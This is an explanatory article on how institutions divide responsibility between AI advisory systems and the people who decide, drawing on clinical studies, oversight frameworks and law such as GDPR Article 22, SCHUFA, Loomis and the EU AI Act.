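# Human oversight of AI systems that advise on decisions: how institutions divide responsibility

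## What does it mean for an AI system to advise and a person to decide?

In hospitals, insurance companies, benefits offices, courts and banks, AI systems propose decisions for which a person or an institution remains responsible. When people check these proposals, it is usually called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)'s *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Institutions arrange this in very different ways, which are easiest to see in a single case.

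IBM designed Watson for Oncology to help cancer doctors choose treatments. The software, trained on medical literature and other data, suggested treatments based on a patient's medical record. Suppose a hospital uses a similar tool for a man with bowel cancer. The tool proposes a chemotherapy regimen, which appears in his file as a draft order, and the pharmacy doesn't prepare the drugs until his oncologist signs the order.

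The tool here is the adviser system, an AI system that proposes a decision which a person or institution is responsible for making. Clinicians would call it clinical decision support, a general term for software that gives them patient-specific information or recommendations. The oncologist is the decider because she has the formal authority to accept, change or reject the proposal. The company that made the tool is the developer, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. An override is any choice to depart from the recommendation, however small, so the oncologist overrides the system if she picks a different drug or cuts the dose by a quarter. She could also hold the order until a new scan comes back. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists suspending an output, along with overriding and disregarding it, as ways for a person to intervene.

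According to the EDPS, Watson recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases, including chemotherapy that did not suit the patient's condition. The providers had relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the software to challenge it with confidence. The oncologists always had the authority to decide, but that does not show how much they decided in practice.

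### What the software has already done by the time the doctor signs

The signature comes late in the process. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer an influential way of describing what comes before it. They sort the functions that a machine can take over into four classes, which in the cancer case look like this:

1. Information acquisition: pulling the pathology report, the scans and the blood results into one place.
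2. Information analysis: working out from these how far the cancer has spread and how likely it is to return.
3. Decision and action selection: picking a regimen.
4. Action implementation: sending the order to the pharmacy and setting the infusion pump.

Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. A hospital might automate the gathering of results, split the analysis between software and the oncologist, and have a nurse operate the infusion pump. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An oncologist who used to write treatment plans now checks them, which calls for different habits.

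The word "advice" mostly belongs to the third function, and even there it covers a wide range. The hospital could set up the same tool in any of these ways:

| What the tool puts on the screen | What the oncologist does | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's results, with no suggestion | Works out the options and picks one | No order exists |
| Every regimen that the guidelines allow | Picks one | No order exists |
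| A ranked shortlist | Picks one, or looks beyond the list | No order exists |
| One regimen, as a draft order | Signs, edits or rejects it | The draft waits |
| One regimen, with a time limit for objections | Stops it or lets it run | The order goes to the pharmacy |

A hospital could describe all five rows as "the doctor decides". In the first four, treatment goes ahead only if the oncologist acts, but in the last it goes ahead unless she intervenes. If her ward round overruns and she doesn't intervene in time, she has in effect approved the treatment.

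Product descriptions often blur these settings. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. A police tool in England shows why the distinction can matter. In 2017 Durham Constabulary began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Its output was a prediction, which belongs to the analysis stage, and officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. But the EDPS notes that officers frequently followed the tool, and that its scores guided decisions about whom to charge and whom to release onto a rehabilitation programme. Some authors call this quasi-automation. The EDPS wants deployers to treat a system as if it operated autonomously wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations, though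 it does not claim that every system that makes recommendations is an automated decision-maker.

Even a tool that only gathers facts has some influence on the decision. If the software fails to fetch a letter from another hospital about the patient's heart trouble, the oncologist will still choose freely among regimens, but without knowing that the heart trouble should rule some of them out.

### Where the person stands, and when the review happens

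Three phrases describe the person's position. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the oncologist does by signing the draft order. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene, as in the time-limit version in the last row of the table. A human over the loop (also "human in command") sets the rules and limits and reviews overall performance without examining single cases. A hospital committee is over the loop when it allows the tool for bowel cancer and forbids it for rare tumours. This is also institutional oversight, meaning an organisation's control over whether, where and how a system is used.

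*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the terms with examples from clinical trials. A researcher is in the loop when software screens volunteers for eligibility and the researcher confirms its selections. A person is on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and escalates those with a coding discrepancy or a doubt about seriousness or cause. Escalation means passing a case to a person because it is uncertain, risky or outside the rules. The paper's example of human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's predictions of safety risks, which would be in the loop by the definitions above. The terms are used this loosely across the literature, so it helps to check who has to act before a decision takes effect, whatever the arrangement is called.

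The same doctor can also hold two positions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task layer, where people do the work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work. In one example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who reads the flagged scan and makes the diagnosis belongs to the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who watches for drift in the software's performance belong to the oversight layer. But the paper also counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a specific patient as doing real-time oversight. Both descriptions are fair, because the doctor who signs the report is treating a patient and checking the software in the same few minutes, and the first job can easily take attention away from the second.

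Institutions also choose whether a person reviews a decision before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (retrospective review). The EDPS regards the moment before an output takes effect as potentially the most consequential, since a person can still prevent the harm. Online platforms mostly rely on retrospective review. Software can take a post down at once, and EU law brings in "appropriately qualified staff" only afterwards, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points out. That may be tolerable for a post, which can be restored, but a drug can't be taken back out of a patient, so retrospective review of a chemotherapy order mainly protects later patients.

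In a sampling audit, people review a chosen fraction of decisions. The EDPS gives 10 per cent of the logs as an example and asks that the sample include different types of outcome. The hospital would therefore sample orders that oncologists accepted as well as orders they overrode, because an audit of overrides alone would miss bad advice that oncologists accepted.

An institution can also require prior human review for some outcomes and not others. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes software that helps allocate humanitarian aid. Its governing rule is that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Prior review is therefore compulsory for rejections, where a mistake would deprive someone of aid.

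### Automation bias

A person placed at the right point in a decision may still fail to check the system's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system missed, with too little independent checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links both to imperfect aids, and all aids are imperfect.

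Software that looks for bleeding in head scans highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. If it highlights a harmless shadow and the radiologist diagnoses a bleed because of the highlight, she has made an error of commission. If it highlights nothing and she misses a bleed she would have found without the software, she has made an error of omission.

Safeguards built around a signature mainly address errors of commission, such as a wrong draft order, which the oncologist has a chance to check before she signs. If the tool fails to give a warning, nothing prompts her to look. She will find the problem only if she reviews the record as though the tool did not exist, which is much of the work the hospital bought the tool to save.

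By this definition, bias depends on whether the person checked the advice, so agreement alone is not a sign of it. A doctor who examines the record and reaches the same answer as the software has done her job. An acceptance rate of 98 per cent could equally result from careful review of an excellent tool or from no review at all. A doctor who overrides good advice on a hunch also makes a mistake, but of a different kind.

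### Cause, liability and accountability

When advice goes wrong, people ask who was responsible, which combines several questions that need separate answers. Causal responsibility concerns what caused the harm. Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or orders to pay. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right.

A captain can be held responsible for an accident that the design of his ship's navigation system helped cause. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) traces the collision to several causes. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering,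 but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. When the paper was written, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system, though it planned to replace the touchscreens with physical controls after surveying its crews.

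The hospital could end up in much the same position. Suppose the man with bowel cancer receives too high a dose because the tool relied on a kidney result from last year. The old result, the tool's failure to check its date and the oncologist's signature all helped to cause the overdose. A court might order the hospital to pay, but that wouldn't determine who should explain the error to the patient or get the tool corrected, and neither would knowing the causes. The oncologist can explain the error, but she can't rewrite the software. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, and the hospital comes close to that if hers is the only name on the order.

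### Why institutions keep a person at all

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a policymaker might want a human in the loop. A few, such as slowing the process down or preserving jobs, are rarely advertised. Four reasons matter most where AI systems advise on decisions about individuals.

The most obvious reason to have a person decide is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, with no human involved, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them did not check. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those determinations were wrong, against 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The error rate was far too high even with human review, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what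 the reviewers contributed.

The person deciding may also know something about the individual case that the system does not take into account. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a practising Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust for this. The software is working as designed, and a test of its average accuracy might not reveal the problem.

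Legitimacy is a separate reason for a person to decide, and it would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes safety, the avoidance of certain harms, from legitimacy, which depends on whether proper procedures authorised a decision and whether the people it affects can challenge it. A treatment recommendation can be statistically sound and still leave the patient unable to understand or contest the trade-off between a longer life and a worse one. It is less clear how much a human decider adds. A piece on Verfassungsblog raises the question of whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. Presence alone seems a weak basis. A doctor adds more if she can give reasons and change her mind when the patient objects than if she only reads out the screen.

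Lastly, institutions want a named person to answer for the decision, so that the patient, the regulator and the court have someone to question. Because this takes only a signature, it is the easiest of the four purposes to achieve and the easiest to mistake for the others.

One arrangement can serve some of these purposes and fail at the rest. A sampling audit may expose a recurring dosing error but do nothing for a patient whose order fell outside the sample. A complaints procedure brings in individual facts and gives people a hearing, but only if they complain. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that advises on public benefits. The official register of algorithms states that the caseworker has the final say. In the paper's hypothetical example, the government data behind a recommendation is out of date, the caseworker does not notice, and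 a citizen loses a benefit she is entitled to, even though someone is accountable for the refusal.

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do, and that unless they say so, nobody can judge whether the requirement has worked. An oncologist's signature is enough if a hospital only wants a named person on the order, but if it wants her to catch wrong doses, it has to find out whether she had time to check the date of the patient's kidney test.

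## How do institutions divide the work between the system and the person?

Whether an oncologist has time to check the date of a kidney test depends largely on how her hospital organises her work. Someone decided how many orders she signs in an hour, what her screen shows and whom she can phone when she is unsure, but often no policy document mentions these decisions. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to write such arrangements down. It adapts the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people organise their repeated dealings with one another, and tests the approach on clinical oversight in England and Wales.

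### Ostrom's seven kinds of rule

Ostrom described institutions by their "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people pick up on the job whether or not anyone has written them down. She sorted them into seven kinds. For the man with bowel cancer, in a British hospital, they look something like this:

1. Position rules fix which roles exist. His care involves a consultant (a senior specialist), doctors in training, nurses and a pharmacist.
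2. Boundary rules govern who may enter a role and who must leave it. The General Medical Council licenses doctors, the royal colleges set requirements for each specialty, and a tribunal can end a career.
3. Choice rules fix what each person may do. A junior doctor may prepare the order, but how much they may do alone depends on whether the consultant is around and how far she trusts them.
4. Aggregation rules turn separate choices into one decision. Specialists discuss the case at a meeting, the patient has his say, and one named consultant carries the responsibility.
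5. Information rules determine what each person knows, from the notes, from handovers between shifts and from questioning one another.
6. Payoff rules attach rewards and penalties. A consultant who misses an error may face sanctions, and a junior's progress depends partly on what the consultant thinks of them.
7. Scope rules limit the possible outcomes. National guidance and the hospital's budget rule out some treatments before anyone meets the patient.

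An adviser system changes several of these rules, including those about information, even if nobody intended it to. A consultant checks a junior doctor's plan largely by asking questions, such as why the junior chose this drug and whether it is safe for the patient's heart. If the junior hesitates, she knows where to look more closely. When software displays a regimen without reasons, she has no reasoning to question. A chatbot can reply to her questions, but a fluent reply doesn't show how the software arrived at the regimen. Questioning a junior doctor can also fail, because juniors sometimes keep quiet in front of seniors, even about facts that matter.

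The payoffs also change: a consultant who corrects a junior gets a better colleague, but Morgan and colleagues doubt that she has a comparable incentive to spend time correcting software. They also worry about the boundary rules, because if software takes over the tasks on which junior doctors practise, the next generation of consultants may never learn enough to oversee it. The digital specialists who do understand the software have little standing, because the health service has put many of them on an administrative pay scale and few hold senior posts.

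Morgan and colleagues conclude that "team in the loop" describes hospital oversight better than "human in the loop". They worked mostly from existing literature and did not test whether hospitals that draw up such a description of their oversight catch more errors. The description is still useful as a checklist. For example, a hospital that says only "a doctor reviews the output" has stated a choice rule but none of the other six types of rule.

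### Seven arrangements compared

Most arrangements in use are variants or combinations of the seven below.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | When review happens | Errors it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on each recommendation | The system | The person | Before the decision takes effect | Bad proposals that the person recognises; rarely things the system failed to mention | A person's attention on every case |
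| Person judges first, then sees the advice | Both, separately | The person | Before | Errors by either side, where the two disagree | A full human judgement on every case, plus time to settle disagreements |
| System checks the person's decision | The person | The person | Before, as the person works | Human slips that the software recognises | Time spent on alerts, including false ones |
| System sorts cases by risk | The system ranks, people judge | One reviewer or several | Before | Mistakes by one reviewer in cases rated high; fewer of them in cases rated low | Less than full review, but fewer second looks |
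| Escalation of exceptions | The system | The system for routine cases, a person for the rest | Before, for exceptions only | Cases the system flags as uncertain or outside the rules; not its confident mistakes | Staff on call |
| Retrospective review | The system or a person | Whoever acted; the reviewer may correct | After | Recurring faults, and single errors that people can still reverse | Little per decision; some harm has already happened |
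| Control by a committee | Staff who want to use a tool | The committee, on whether and where to use it | Before launch and at intervals | Unsuitable tools and declining performance; not a single bad decision | Scarce expert time, and delay |

The arrangement in the second row is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to lean too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. A doctor who writes down her own answer first has something to compare the advice with, but the software saves her no thinking. Having several people read each radiology scan has a similar drawback. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, note that multiple readers improve accuracy but add considerably to the mental load.

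Escalating only some questions to people appears to take less staff time. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot, answers questions from community health workers in India. When it cannot answer, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, and their replies improve the chatbot's knowledge base. This works to the extent that the chatbot can detect when it cannot answer reliably, because the nurse-midwives do not see the questions it answers confidently but wrongly.

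The best-known test of sorting cases by risk is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Software scored each mammogram so that radiologists could read low-risk images once and high-risk ones twice. Radiologists usually read every image twice, so this approach saves work by dropping the second reading of low-risk images. Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that AI-aided mammography can cut workload significantly with no loss in cancer detection.

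A trial of this kind also needs to look at interval cancers, which doctors find between two screenings, because a count of cancers found at screening leaves out the ones that were missed. For example, the software might give a low score to an image with a faint tumour, and the single reader might miss it. The woman would get an all-clear, and the tumour would be found months later. Even a reassuring count of interval cancers would apply only to the software, thresholds and radiologists in that trial, not to a screening programme that normally has one reader and wants to go down to none.

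Institutions can also combine these arrangements or move between them, as Utah does by reducing review in stages. The Mo chat service, run by the French company Alan, keeps high-risk conversations away from the software and assigns every other conversation to a general practitioner. The doctor must rate each of the software's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. This provides close supervision but requires a doctor to be available for every chat.

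### An AI takes the history and a physician signs off

Google's researchers wanted to avoid that bottleneck. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or treatment advice specific to that patient. A separate part of the software checks each message before the patient sees it and, if it contains such advice, rewrites it up to three times. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Since the patient has already left the chat, physicians can do this whenever they have time.

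Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scripted cases with actors as patients. Each case went to g-AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed and edited the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Another 19 physicians graded the drafts before and after the edits.

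g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures. Software scored the leading diagnosis in its cases as matching the scripted condition 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 per cent for the early-career physicians. The reviewing physicians sent g-AMIE's message, edited or unedited, in 93.3 per cent of cases. Their reviews took about 40 per cent less time than physicians had spent on a whole text consultation in an earlier study.

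The reviewers' edits, however, improved the diagnosis in fewer than 7 per cent of g-AMIE's cases and made it worse in 21.7 per cent. They improved the diagnosis more often when a human had written the draft, in 20 per cent of the early-career physicians' cases and about 17 per cent of the other human-drafted cases. The graders also judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43.3 per cent of g-AMIE's cases.

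Part of this may be a statistical effect, because a strong draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Vedadi and colleagues also note that their grading scales poorly captured the purpose of many edits, such as correcting details the system had made up or telling the patient to seek urgent care. Editing improved recommendations for follow-up but tended to worsen the choice of tests. The reviewers also had no training in the task. In interviews, they complained that they could not contact the patient directly or escalate a case flexibly, which in Ostrom's terms means the choice rule was too restrictive.

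Physician review may still be useful despite this result. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, an error a physician could catch by reading the transcript. But the result suggests that adding a physician to a good system doesn't always improve on the system alone. Here, the physician's sign-off provided accountability more reliably than it improved diagnoses.

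Every patient was an actor with a script and every case had a known answer, so the study can't show how the arrangement works in a clinic, where patients describe their symptoms vaguely and physicians have other patients waiting. The researchers told reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but nobody could come to harm. The human comparison groups were doing an unfamiliar job, since physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong. The time saving is based on a comparison with a different study. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

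### The system checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and software checks them for problems. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background of the electronic record and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool reviews the record so far. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell means it has advice, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they may leave the decision unchanged.

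Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda also tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it embarrassing to take it back.

For the study, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The comparison covers 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, between January and April 2025. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool or the study's purpose rated the records of 5,666 visits drawn at random. In the main period, which began in March, they found fewer errors of every type among clinicians with the tool:

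| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

In absolute terms, that is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. This is a large effect for a tool that covers nearly everything a clinic does.

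Penda also had to get clinicians to act on the software's alerts. In the first month, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, whether the tool showed them the alerts or generated them silently. Treatment errors were only 4.3 per cent lower among clinicians with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. Penda then sped up the system, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

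Penda had changed the information rules with the software and the payoff rules with the coaching and rankings. Only the clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the trial measures the effect of the whole package, not how much a hospital would gain from buying the software alone. Even with coaching, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts drifted back towards their old habits by the end.

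Clinicians may have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group that could see the alerts, and did not fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues read this as clinicians avoiding mistakes before the software could point them out. The study did not examine whether clinicians would keep the habit if Penda switched the tool off.

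The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6 per cent of the visits they rated where the software's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68.1 per cent where it was red. The colours are informative, but a clinician who is less careful after a green response will miss many errors. In one reported incident, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and the software did not suggest a safer one. Korom and colleagues found no incident in which the software's advice actively caused harm.

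The patients' own reports are weak evidence of the tool's effect. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be chance. Around 60 per cent of patients gave no answer, and the study had too few patients to detect so small a difference. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, presumably because they had got the medicines they wanted.

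The error ratings have a weakness because the physicians judged written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same record agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. The tool also made visits about a quarter longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, and a busier clinic may not have that time. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

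### Information or a recommendation?

Penda's tool gives no alert unless it finds a problem. Most clinical advice software instead shows the doctor a recommendation, and the British project Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) examined whether software should do this. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports how 21 clinicians handled simulated consultations about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. Actors played the patients in the face-to-face consultations. The researchers scripted the software's output, which let them include advice that contradicted clinical guidance or oversimplified the case.

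Each clinician worked through three cases with three of six set-ups. One set-up had no AI. In three others, the software gave only a recommendation, only relevant information such as risk figures, or both. In the remaining two, the software had already talked to the patient. In one of these, it passed the conversation and its suggestions to the clinician before a normal appointment. In the other, it agreed on a decision with the patient, and the clinician could approve that decision or hold a consultation instead.

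Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having the figures but disliked being given a simple answer to a complicated question. One obstetric clinician complained that the software had not accounted for the patient's trauma from her last delivery. Another was right but began to doubt herself because the software favoured a vaginal birth. Lawton and colleagues recommend that, until lawmakers revise product liability law, hospitals use tools that give clinicians information rather than recommendations.

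The study alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Clinicians' preferences do not measure their accuracy, and the project does not report the quality of decisions separately for each set-up. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts judged that only 10 per cent of consultations fell below expectations, which suggests that most participants coped with bad advice whatever its form. Information without a recommendation can also influence how clinicians act. One participant described acting as "a vessel to communicate the facts" in two consultations, and the software had given no recommendation in one of them.

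The clearest result came from the set-up in which the software agreed a decision with the patient. Every clinician who received it called the patient in, so a design that should in theory save a consultation saved none. In Google's study, by contrast, physicians sent the drafted message in more than nine cases out of ten. The difference may be due to what the patient already believed. Patients in Google's study had been promised nothing, so the physician was still free to decide. The British clinicians would have had to approve or undo something the patient had already accepted, and at least one felt that she needed more information first. Only some of the 21 clinicians saw this version, and none of them faced the pressure to sign that comes with a waiting room full of real patients.

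### Control above the single case

All of these designs depend on choices that a doctor in a consultation can't make, such as when an alert should turn red or whether the hospital should have bought the tool. AMIA, an American association of specialists in medical informatics, wants policymakers to treat those choices as part of human oversight. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divide the human in the loop into four loops:

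- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to develop and refine the tool.
- In the clinical loop, a clinician receives the output and accepts, changes or overrides it.
- In the governance loop, an institution decides which tools to deploy, where, and on what evidence.
- In the learning loop, people monitor performance after launch, look for drift and bias, and take responsibility when the model changes.

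The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues that a clinician who checks the output has too little information to be the only safeguard. It says developers should disclose where the training data came from and what the tool is for, and provide something like a drug label with indications and contraindications. It wants people, not only another AI, to review a system's explanations and documentation. It also asks for consistent federal law instead of differing state rules, and for closer attention to systems that keep learning after launch, since the version in use may no longer be the one a committee approved.

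The proposals are based on the principle that oversight should increase with the risk of harm. However, AMIA measures risk partly by how much human supervision a tool has, and describes tools with a clinician between the tool and the patient as generally lower risk. A developer could then make a tool appear less risky by requiring a clinician's signature, a safeguard AMIA itself considers too weak. A committee would do better to start with the harm a wrong recommendation could cause, and count the clinician's review as protection only once it has evidence that the review catches errors.

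## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Laws usually require a person to take part in the decision but leave open what that person has to do. A hospital committee that waits for evidence before it trusts a clinician's review therefore does more than most laws require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 laws, draft laws, court rulings, guidance documents and manuals by the human involvement they call for. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require that a person keep the discretion to depart from the software's output, and seven require the person's part to be "meaningful". The survey covers government and predates several of the rules below, but recent laws for hospitals and insurers use much the same three ideas.

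We can test all of these rules on one case. At the end of a shift, a hospital doctor opens a list of 200 treatment recommendations from an adviser system. She has the authority to reject any of them, but she selects all 200 and clicks "approve" without opening any of the records. For rules that cover insurers, the case is a doctor on the insurer's staff who does the same with 200 proposed refusals.

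### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the model for the first group. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

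The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely". As Green points out, even nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the letter of the rule, so an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having someone click to approve each decision. But under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office considers a decision still covered if a human merely rubber-stamped it. Read literally, Article 22 does not cover any of the 200 decisions the doctor approved with a click, but on the regulators' reading they are all still solely automated, so the hospital needs one of the exceptions.

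In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would be left without protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency that could explain it had officially made no decision.

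After SCHUFA, whether somebody clicked to approve an outcome matters less than how far the outcome depended on the software. That looks bad for the doctor, since the software settled all 200 outcomes. But the judgment is about a score that one company passes to another, and a court would have to extend it to a tool that a hospital runs for its own doctors. The Court also didn't say how strong the reliance has to be. Strong reliance was easy to find in SCHUFA, because the referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A court would also need to know what the doctor did, since a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether anyone checked the software's advice.

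The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. On paper, organisations can therefore no longer avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the decision, although the Act leaves it to ministers to spell out what "meaningful" covers. The Act also loosens the restriction itself, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

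Decisions that use health data remain under tighter limits, so the doctor's hospital gains little. If the doctor approved 200 treatments without reading them, the decisions would probably count as solely automated, and the hospital would again need consent or a specific legal basis. A bank whose employee did the same with 200 loan applications could admit that the software decides and offer the safeguards. That may well be better than paying someone to approve applications unread. But the applicant would then have to request a human review, and Green objects that many people lack the means or the knowledge to do so, and that the harm has often happened by the time they get one.

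### Freedom to disagree

Ten of the fourteen documents in Green's second group concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare, and all ten stress that the person deciding is free to disagree with the score. The best-known is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. Eric Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process, meaning a fair legal procedure, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

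The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but a score may not determine the sentence. Judges must use their discretion in each case, and each score must come with a list of concerns raised about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one if it may only inform sentences that the judge would have reached anyway. This argument is slightly too simple, since a score could change the sentence in a few close cases without being the sole basis for any of them. The court's position is still hard to apply, because judges can't easily tell which cases those are. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people, without realising it, to give risk more weight relative to the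 other factors they were meant to consider.

The batch of 200 passes this kind of test easily. The doctor could have rejected every recommendation, and a rule that protects her freedom to disagree doesn't require her to use it. A *Loomis*-style warning wouldn't add much either, since she would receive the same list of concerns 200 times.

### "Meaningful" review and the EU AI Act

None of the seven documents in the third group defines "meaningful" precisely. Green finds three elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the output. The doctor can disagree with the system, but she clearly did not weigh all the relevant information, because she looked only at the list.

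The EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote, sets out this approach in the most detail. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses people for public benefits or credit, and AI in many medical devices. Article 14 is addressed to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

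- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

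Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per person. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, given the evidence Green cites that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify. The Act sets an exact requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

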